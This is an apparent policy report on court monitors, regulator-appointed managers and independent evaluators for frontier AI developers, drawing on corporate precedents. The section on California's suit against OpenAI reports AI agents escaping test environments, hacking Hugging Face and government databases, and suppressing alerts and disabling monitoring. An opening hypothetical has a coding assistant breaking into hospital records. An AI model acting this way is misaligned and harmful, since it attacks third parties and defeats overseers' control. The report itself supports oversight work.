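Suppose the untested coding assistant from the earlier example had used its internet access to break into a hospital's records, and a state had sued the developer and won. If the judge copied the monitorships that American prosecutors use in foreign bribery cases, which often last about three years, the appointment might go like this:

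1. The judge orders the developer to keep staff from using any model that has not passed the hacking test, and appoints a monitor to check. The order says what she may see and who receives her reports.
2. The developer signs a contract to pay the monitor and her team, but only the judge can dismiss her.
3. In the first two months or so, she writes a work plan. She will try to get past the gate that should block untested models, compare the running models with the register of test results, and interview everyone who can grant an exception. The developer and the state comment on the plan, and the judge settles any dispute.
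4. After several months of work, she reports to the judge and the state that updated models still get through on their predecessors' results. She recommends that the gate check version numbers.
5. The developer adopts her recommendation or proposes another repair that would work as well.
6. She returns about once a year to see whether the repair has held and to look for new problems.
7. Near the end, she reports whether the controls work. The judge can release the developer or extend the appointment. If the developer has disobeyed the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it.

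In bribery cases, prosecutors rather than judges usually impose monitors. They file charges and suspend them while the company keeps to an agreement, which may require a monitor. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can revive the charges.

A legal order can also limit what a monitor may investigate. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor its antitrust compliance for two years. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview its top executives and directors, and asked the courts to stop him. In 2014 an appeals court let him continue, on the understanding that he would assess Apple's policies and training but would not investigate whether its employees were obeying the law. Under the same limits, the monitor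 in the example could confirm that the developer has a rule about untested models and has explained it to staff, but she could not look for untested models herself.

### Facebook's privacy order

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, put Facebook under a privacy order that required an outside assessment every two years. The accountancy firm PwC carried out the assessments, and its report for the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working. But Facebook had learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

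On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook, now called Meta, would pay $5 billion for breaking the first order and accept a stricter one for 20 years. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The new order tried to repair the weaknesses of the old one:

- A privacy committee of independent directors oversees the company's privacy programme. Removing a member takes a supermajority of the board, so the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot do it alone.
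- The FTC must approve the outside assessor and can remove it. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what managers say.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. Anyone who certifies this falsely risks civil and criminal penalties.
- The company must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launching it. When an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the FTC within 30 days.

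In May 2023 the FTC claimed that Meta had broken this order too. It said the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. It also accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court. In March 2024 a judge refused to halt the FTC's proceeding. No court has found that Meta broke the order.

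If the FTC was right, the committee and the personal certifications did not keep the programme working properly, but the assessor did its job much better than PwC had. It found the gaps, and the FTC heard about them. However, the assessor had no power to delay a product, and the FTC took three years to propose giving it that power.

### Two casinos in Australia

Australian casino regulators have gone much further. In October 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found Crown Melbourne unsuitable to hold its casino licence. The casino had, among other things, facilitated money laundering, exploited problem gamblers and underpaid its gambling tax. But the commissioner, former judge Ray Finkelstein, advised against cancelling the licence immediately, partly because this would hurt thousands of employees and others who had done nothing wrong.

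The state of Victoria gave Crown two years to reform under a special manager, Stephen O'Bryan, who had previously led the state's anti-corruption commission. He reported to the regulator and could see the casino's records, attend board meetings and direct the company to do something or stop doing it. After the two years, Crown would automatically lose its licence unless the regulator was clearly satisfied that the company had become suitable to hold it.

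Crown could only lose by delaying, whereas under most regulation a company can gain from delay because the authority has to prove that it deserves to lose its permission. In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown had become suitable again, and Crown kept its licence.

It is hard to know how much of the credit belongs to O'Bryan, because Crown also replaced most of its directors and senior executives. In 2022, the investment firm Blackstone bought the company and the regulator fined Crown A$200 million. Blackstone had just paid billions for Crown, so it had a strong reason to cooperate with O'Bryan, whose report could save the casino's licence.

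The Star in Sydney was much less cooperative. After an inquiry by the barrister Adam Bell found it unsuitable in 2022, the regulator in New South Wales suspended its licence, fined it A$100 million and appointed Nicholas Weeks as manager. The casino stayed open under his control. Weeks had even more formal power than O'Bryan, and the regulator repeatedly extended his appointment.

In 2024 Bell led a second inquiry into how The Star had behaved under the manager. It uncovered messages in which the executive chairman, David Foster, and the chief executive, Robbie Cooke, discussed a possible shareholder lawsuit against Weeks and the head of the regulator, and getting rid of both. Staff had falsified records of welfare checks on gamblers. A faulty machine had paid out about A$3 million to customers over several weeks before anyone stopped it. Foster and Cooke left the company, and Bell concluded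 that The Star was still unsuitable.

The second inquiry shows how much a company can withhold from a manager who has legal control of it. Weeks could give orders, but he still depended on staff to keep honest records and on executives to tell him about problems. A manager appointed to a frontier developer would depend on its staff and executives even more, because an outsider can learn how a casino works much faster than how a training run works.

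### Cost, secrecy and repeat offences

American monitorships can be expensive. Bromwich charged Apple $1,100 an hour, and his first bill, for two weeks, came to more than $138,000. In 2007 the medical device maker Zimmer disclosed that it expected to pay former attorney general John Ashcroft's firm between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months of monitoring. Such sums would not matter much to a frontier developer, though they would to a small company. The developer would probably be hurt more by the time its senior safety staff had to spend dealing with the monitor.

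The public usually learns little about what a monitor finds. In 2012, HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through the bank, and it accepted a monitor for five years. When a customer asked to see one of the monitor's reports, a judge ordered its release with redactions, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. Opponents of release argued that employees would be less frank and that criminals could learn about the bank's weaknesses. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor who studies monitorships, has argued that the public should still learn how each monitorship turns out, since prosecutors use monitors to protect the public.

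This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether monitors work. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements with companies, including those with monitors, reduced crime. In 2021 the deputy attorney general said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure covers companies with and without monitors, so it is weak evidence about monitors. Comparing the two groups would also be inconclusive, because prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least.

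Individual cases show that a monitor doesn't reliably prevent further misconduct. The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson accepted a monitor in 2019 when it settled a bribery case. In 2023 it pleaded guilty and paid another $206 million, largely because it had failed to give prosecutors information that the settlement required. Monitors sometimes find important problems, but nobody has good evidence of how often they prevent them.

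### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit, whose Safety and Security Committee is meant to oversee the company. The suit creates the first real chance of an imposed monitor at a frontier developer.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the attack on Hugging Face, which it describes as "entirely foreseeable". Its main allegations are these:

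- OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its models while experimenting on them, but assured the public that it kept the experiments under strict control and constant oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
- Its agents also got into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.
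- It has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports of losing control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is still higher than any the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

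Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

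Bonta has subpoenas and the quarterly meetings OpenAI agreed to in 2025, but he says he still can't get a complete list of incidents. If he is right, this is a strong argument for a monitor, because one with a right to search the company's logs would not have to wait for OpenAI to compile the list.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a claim that somebody's conduct endangers a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

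The first ground could matter well beyond this case. A company that says it keeps a voluntary safety promise when it doesn't may be deceiving its customers. If the court agrees, companies could become legally answerable for much of what they publish about safety. That would give them a good reason to keep their promises but also, as with compliance audits, to make vaguer ones.

### Whether the suit asks for a monitor

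IBTimes UK lists the remedies as injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. News reports of the suit do not mention an independent monitor. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such monitoring systems are mostly software that watches AI agents, whereas an imposed monitor would oversee OpenAI itself, including whether it runs that software properly.

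The judge could still appoint a monitor. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent further violations, and expressly mentions appointing a receiver, who takes charge of property or a business for the court. Appointing a monitor would be a milder step. The two sides could also agree on a monitor in a settlement, which is how most American companies that have monitors get them.

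If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents and two defendants would total $400,000, which alone would not change much. The court might instead count misleading statements, or the people who received them, and reach a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its many misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. But the injunction is likely to matter more than the penalties, and someone will have to check whether OpenAI obeys it.

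OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

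Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research investigate this one. But his reply doesn't address the most important charge for monitoring, that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents. OpenAI could rebut it fairly easily by handing over the list. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI announced its four agreements with outside evaluators in the same week as the suit. The agreements might persuade a judge that an imposed monitor is unnecessary, but they shouldn't count for too much. OpenAI chose the evaluators and negotiated the limits of their work, and none of the evaluators is responsible for telling California whether OpenAI is obeying the law.

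An earlier lawsuit also sought to put an outside body over OpenAI. In 2023 anonymous users asked a federal court to freeze the company's products until, among other things, it set up an independent council to approve uses of them in advance, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. No court granted the request. Bonta's case is much stronger because he represents the state and can point to an actual attack.

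### What the FTC's inquiry has led to

The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

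In October, as part of the inquiry, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about their privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also plans to seek testimony from top executives. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), written at the start of October, reports that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what enforcement might follow. The agency has since announced no complaint, settlement or monitor.

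The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC, like California, is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did. It used the same approach against Facebook. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and fine the company for later breaking it. A first order against OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore carry no fine but still give the FTC an assessor and a standard to enforce for 20 years.

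The FTC may not want such an order. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. The FTC's powers also cover only unfair and deceptive practices. It could plausibly act on a false claim about safeguards, but it would have more trouble acting against a company that openly admitted its safeguards were poor.

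NDTV Profit reports that the FTC was also expected to examine METR. METR has seen a lot of confidential material at the leading developers, and a confidentiality agreement usually doesn't protect documents from a government subpoena. Developers may become more cautious about what they show evaluators they invite, which would make access imposed by a regulator or a court more valuable.

### What would carry over to a frontier developer

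The part of the Facebook order best suited to overseeing a fast-moving developer is the review before each new or modified product, because it happens when the company changes something rather than on a fixed schedule. The FTC's 2023 proposal would have strengthened this by making launches wait for the assessor. An order against an AI developer would also need to cover internal use and define "modified" carefully, because a model that receives internet access or permission to run other agents can become much more dangerous without any new training. But if every small update had to wait for a monitor, the monitor would soon approve updates without reading them, so the order should require the wait only for changes that could plausibly add a dangerous capability or weaken a safeguard.

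A deadline like Crown's would also work well for AI developers. American developers have no licence to lose, but a judge could forbid a particular activity, such as running hacking evaluations on a network with any route to the internet, until the developer proves that it can do so safely. The developer would then want the monitor to finish quickly, which would give it a reason to supply the evidence. Regulators could do the same with a licence if Congress ever creates one.

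Appointing a manager to run the whole company, as Weeks ran The Star, would probably be a mistake. Few people outside the leading developers could take charge of a large training run, and most of those who could would come from a competitor. The power to pause a run or disconnect a model is easier to use well. The monitor would still need a technical team to know when to use it, though the summer pilot at OpenAI suggests the team need not be large.

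Personal certification should work at least as well for AI developers as it does for Facebook, provided the chief executive signs each time a model goes into internal use and not only at the end of the quarter. An executive who signs 40 pages of general assurances can later claim to have misunderstood them, but it is harder to misunderstand a statement that a particular model passed particular tests and that its monitoring is switched on.

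Other features of the precedents are too slow for frontier AI. At the current pace of releases, about six major models would appear between biennial assessments. Thirty days is a long time to wait for an incident report when the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. An order that named a specific test could become useless once models learned to recognise that test. The judge should specify the required result, such as keeping agents inside their test environment, and let the monitor change the work plan without a new hearing.

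The order would have to state explicitly that the monitor may examine what staff and models actually do, or the developer could narrow her task as Apple narrowed Bromwich's. She would also need to check that the records are complete. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A monitor at OpenAI would therefore have to guard against interference by models, as well as the falsification of records by staff that The Star's manager faced.

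Lawsuits are also a slow way to get a monitor. Bromwich started work 18 months after the Justice Department sued Apple. At that pace, a monitor at OpenAI would start in May 2028, about five major models from now, although a settlement could bring one sooner. A regulator that can suspend a company's licence can move much faster. New South Wales appointed a manager at The Star within two months of receiving Bell's first report.

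## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the monitor

A company under scrutiny pays both a court-appointed monitor and an auditor it hires itself. The monitor can deliver bad news more safely than the auditor, because only the judge can dismiss her. Since a monitor can be independent in some respects and quite dependent in others, it isn't very informative to call her "independent", or to say she isn't because the company pays her.

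### Six things to check

Suppose an auditor learns that a developer's new model gave dangerous answers to 15 of 100 requests for help with biological weapons, and she must decide whether to call this a serious failing. Six facts about her position affect how easily she can do so:

- Selection. If the company interviewed several auditors, it may have picked her because she seemed the least likely to make trouble.
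- Payment. Her fee may depend on the result, or be too low to cover proper tests.
- Dismissal. The company may be able to end her contract, or simply hire somebody else next year.
- Other business. Her firm may earn much more from advising the company or selling its products than from the audit.
- Later employment. She may hope to work for the company, which probably pays better.
- Control of methods. The company may decide which model she tests, with which tools and for how long.

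Anyone with the contracts, accounts and employment records can check all six without judging the auditor's character. The table shows how the six usually apply to the main kinds of monitor.

| | Board committee | Hired auditor | IVO, as proposed in the FRONTIER Act | Embedded evaluator | Court-appointed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The board | The company | The company, from licensed organisations | The company | The judge |
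| Payment | The company | The company | Presumably the company | The company (Accenture) or donors (METR) | The company, on the judge's orders |
| Dismissal | The board or shareholders | The company | The company can switch; the government can revoke the licence | The company, subject to the contract | The judge |
| Other business | Possible, as with OpenAI directors who run its customers | Depends on the law and the contract | Must be independent of the AI industry | Yes for Accenture, none known for METR | The order can forbid it |
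| Later employment | Rarely restricted | Rarely restricted outside financial auditing | Left to regulations | No common rule | Often barred for a period |
| Methods | The committee's choice, using management's information | Auditing standards and an agreed scope | The verifier's plan, which the government approves | Negotiated with the company | The monitor's plan, which the judge supervises |

The power to dismiss a monitor probably matters most, because paying the monitor gives a company little influence if it cannot stop paying. The Star's executives discussed getting rid of their state-appointed manager, but they could not simply dismiss him.

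Evaluators' later employment at the companies gets the least attention, partly because strict rules would have serious drawbacks. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the best evaluators. A ban on joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would do less harm, and would address the more worrying move, from evaluator to employee.

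### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such details change what auditors report comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

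Under the existing system, auditors needed certification and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the visits and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly moved about half of the plants to a reformed system:

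| | Existing system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

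For the back-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the existing system, without warning the auditors, to compare the two groups.

Auditors in the existing system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulates, a kind of air pollution, but 59% of plants exceeded it in the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a made-up figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

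The reforms cut such false readings by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so the improvement can't have come just from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board enforced the limits. It seldom took severe action against plants slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report.

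The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this is weaker evidence because every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time. The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and very tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

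Gujarat has since made random assignment and double-checking part of its rules, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board also adopted a predetermined fee.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators are unlikely to invent test results as Gujarat's auditors did, since many took the job because they worry about the technology. But they make many judgements that could come to favour a client without anyone lying, such as which tests to leave out when time runs short, or whether 15 dangerous answers are a "serious failing" or a "known limitation". The Gujarat audits suggest that the same firm may judge differently when it could lose a client.

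The back-checks are harder to copy. A second engineer in Gujarat could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some checks on AI are nearly as simple, and a saved version of a model has the advantage of not changing in ten days. If one evaluator sent it 100 requests and got 85 refusals, a second could send the same requests and should get about 85 refusals again.

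But regulators mostly want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its developer, and no instrument measures either. Two competent evaluators may disagree because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. A bonus for matching the back-check, as in Gujarat, would then penalize an evaluator who found a danger that the back-check missed.

Testing monitors with planted faults might work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which whoever hires the checker secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. A regulator could have a developer plant a flaw in a test model, or hide a forged approval among its records, and count how many evaluators notice. This would measure competence as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

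Frontier AI also has fewer organisations to match than Gujarat did. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and the plants were fairly similar. Only about five American developers would fall in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and the chief executive of Fathom, which campaigns for private verifiers, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but with so few organisations, the developer and evaluator would often know each other anyway.

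### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers employed by aircraft makers do some of its checking. It used to appoint them itself, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this role. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing set their pay and could end their careers.

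At first the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of 91. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

The House transportation committee's investigation, which ended in September 2020, found that Boeing had known of a serious warning since 2012. That year, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA.

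The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the inspector general concluded that the system did not ensure these employees were independent enough.

By 2024, Congress had required the FAA to approve each representative individually and had banned interference with their work. But an expert panel that Congress ordered found that year that Boeing could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. The FAA had regained some control over selection, but Boeing still controlled payment and, to some extent, dismissal.

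Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than most officials, and American aviation became extremely safe while companies did much of the checking. The inquiries also blamed FAA managers and Boeing's failure to explain MCAS properly, so commercial pressure was only part of the cause. Still, a frontier developer's safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, and a regulator that relied on their test results would need a way to protect those staff from their employer.

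### Accenture, METR and the evaluators' letter

The clearest conflict of interest from an evaluator's other business with a developer arose when Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. The partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so if Accenture's evaluators found those tools unsafe, their colleagues would have more trouble selling them. NPR noted that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

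The evaluators' open letter, published on the same day as the agreement, sets three minimum conditions, according to The Straits Times. Frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and should not accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Many signatories work for organisations that could compete with Accenture for evaluations, so they have an interest too, but the condition has a precedent in American law, which has restricted what else a public company's financial auditor may sell it since 2002.

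Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. This is a reasonable argument for consulting Accenture, but a weaker one for making it the evaluator. A firm of its size can also recruit more people than a nonprofit can. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture may do similar work for other developers. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but would also give it a reason not to frighten future clients.

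METR avoids much of this problem because it relies on donors, accepts no payment for assessing risks and says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But it says that companies give it access to models and free tokens (the units of text by which they normally charge for use), and has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees.

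David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The personal ties are a fair concern, and METR has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. But METR has published findings that embarrassed developers, which is some evidence that the ties don't control its conclusions. Its donors may also push it toward finding more risk, since people who fund research on catastrophic risks from AI tend to think those risks are large.

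Refusing payment also doesn't give an evaluator control over its methods. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI to test Astra for five business days before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and still received only four days. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the company can then release the model without the evaluator's tests.

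Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the White House Accord for not saying how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from the accreditation and stricter standards she recommends. But she is right that a firm should not assess controls it helped to design, and the Accord does not forbid firms from doing so.

### The FRONTIER Act's rules on money

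The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives has firmer rules for compliance auditors than the Accord does. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must also disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on it have.

These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" covers a consulting contract or a joint sales group like Accenture's.

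The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest mostly to the Under Secretary. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. In its yearly report on the supply of verifiers, the Government Accountability Office would also assess their independence and recommend ways to protect it.

Developers would still choose their own IVO, however, and the bill sets no minimum term for an engagement. An IVO that found too many problems could lose all its clients even if it kept its licence. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which is something like a back-check. The bill does not require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, and adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

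### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest reform is a levy, in which developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Cost is a minor obstacle. The 100 verifiers estimated earlier would cost $50 million a year at a guessed $500,000 each, or $10 million for each of five companies. That would be about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

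A fund with five AI developers as contributors could easily become dependent on them, since each would supply about 20% of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008 after years of lenient supervision. The law would have to fix the payments so that no company could reduce or withhold them. A levy also achieves little if the company still chooses the evaluator, because evaluators would keep competing to please it.

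If a regulator assigns the evaluator, the company no longer chooses its own monitor. California's recent recommendations suggest that the state might do this. The main drawback is a worse match between evaluator and company. A newly assigned team might spend months learning how a developer trains its models, and might lack the skills the job needs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, which seems right for AI. Officials could also abuse the power to assign evaluators by sending a friendly one to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival.

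Rotation is common in financial auditing. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, while the United States requires only a change of lead partner after five. A new auditor is meant to have no friendships to protect and no past mistakes to hide. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its environmental auditors were filing false reports, so rotation does little if the company picks the replacement. Rotation also loses the knowledge that the previous auditor built up, and it exposes the developer's secrets to more people. Rotating individual evaluators while keeping the same organisation would avoid some of these problems.

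For now, the best arrangement is probably to assign each monitor to a developer for two or three years, pay it a fixed fee from a levy, and have a second organisation occasionally recheck its work. Compulsory assignment would need a law. Developers could voluntarily start a common fund and have outside trustees choose the evaluators, but any developer could leave when the findings became inconvenient.

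Government evaluators have no client to lose, but their superiors can still overrule them. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Governments also find it hard to pay for enough experts, which is partly why the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Evaluating five AI developers would take far fewer people, but the government would have to compete with those developers to hire them.

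## What monitors must report and what can follow

Even a monitor the company cannot dismiss achieves little if her findings never reach anyone who can act on them. Suppose she discovers that a developer's model normally refuses to help with biological weapons but helps readily when the user words the request in a certain way. An engineer tells her privately that the safety team has known about this for a month. Four audiences have some claim to hear about it, and they need different things.

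- Management has to repair the model, so it needs the exact wording and the test results. The monitor can withhold the engineer's name and the date of her next unannounced test.
- The board needs to know how serious the weakness is, how long staff have known about it, and when management promises to repair it. It can do without the exact wording.
- The regulator needs the monitor's evidence and her opinion of the repair, partly because other developers' models may have the same weakness. There is little reason to withhold anything from it except the engineer's name, though the most dangerous details are safer in a secure room than in an email.
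- The public needs to know that the safeguard failed, whether it works now, and what the monitor could not check. Publishing the wording itself would mostly help attackers.

The White House Accord provides only for reports to the board. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), does more for the regulator and the public. Under the U.S. House text, an IVO must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, which makes it harder for management to have a bad finding softened before officials see it. Officials can also demand the unredacted report and the material behind it. However, the bill doesn't require anyone to show the report to the developer's board, a surprising omission that would be easy to fix.

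Within 30 days of receiving a regular report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or privacy, but it must describe and justify its redactions. Risk-prevention mechanisms are much of what an IVO examines, so a developer could try to black out most of a critical report. If the Commerce Department, the Justice Department or a participating state attorney general objects, the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper. The IVO has no formal right to object, although it could alert an official who does. Journalists can't get the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

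The bill contradicts itself on what officials receive from the lighter compliance audit. One clause lets the developer send them a redacted copy, while another requires it to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Illinois's rules are clearer but give the public less information. According to Mondaq, developers there will have to publish only a high-level summary of the audit, within 30 days, while the state's emergency agency and attorney general can ask for the report itself.

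### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines

An IVO would decide for itself how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would also have to send an out-of-cycle report if new information, new capabilities or a change to a model led it to any of these conclusions:

- An earlier finding that the developer's precautions were good enough no longer holds.
- Repairs that the IVO recommended earlier would no longer be enough.
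- Something the developer told the government after an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is seriously misleading.

Suppose the bill were law, and an IVO sent a favourable regular report on 1 March. On 10 May it learns about the trick with the wording and concludes that its March finding no longer holds. These would be the latest dates for each step:

| | Regular report | Out-of-cycle report |
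|---|---|---|
| IVO reaches its conclusion | Before 1 March | 10 May |
| IVO reports to the developer and the government | 1 March | 17 May |
| Developer tells the IVO what it will do | 15 March | 24 May |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 22 March | 31 May |
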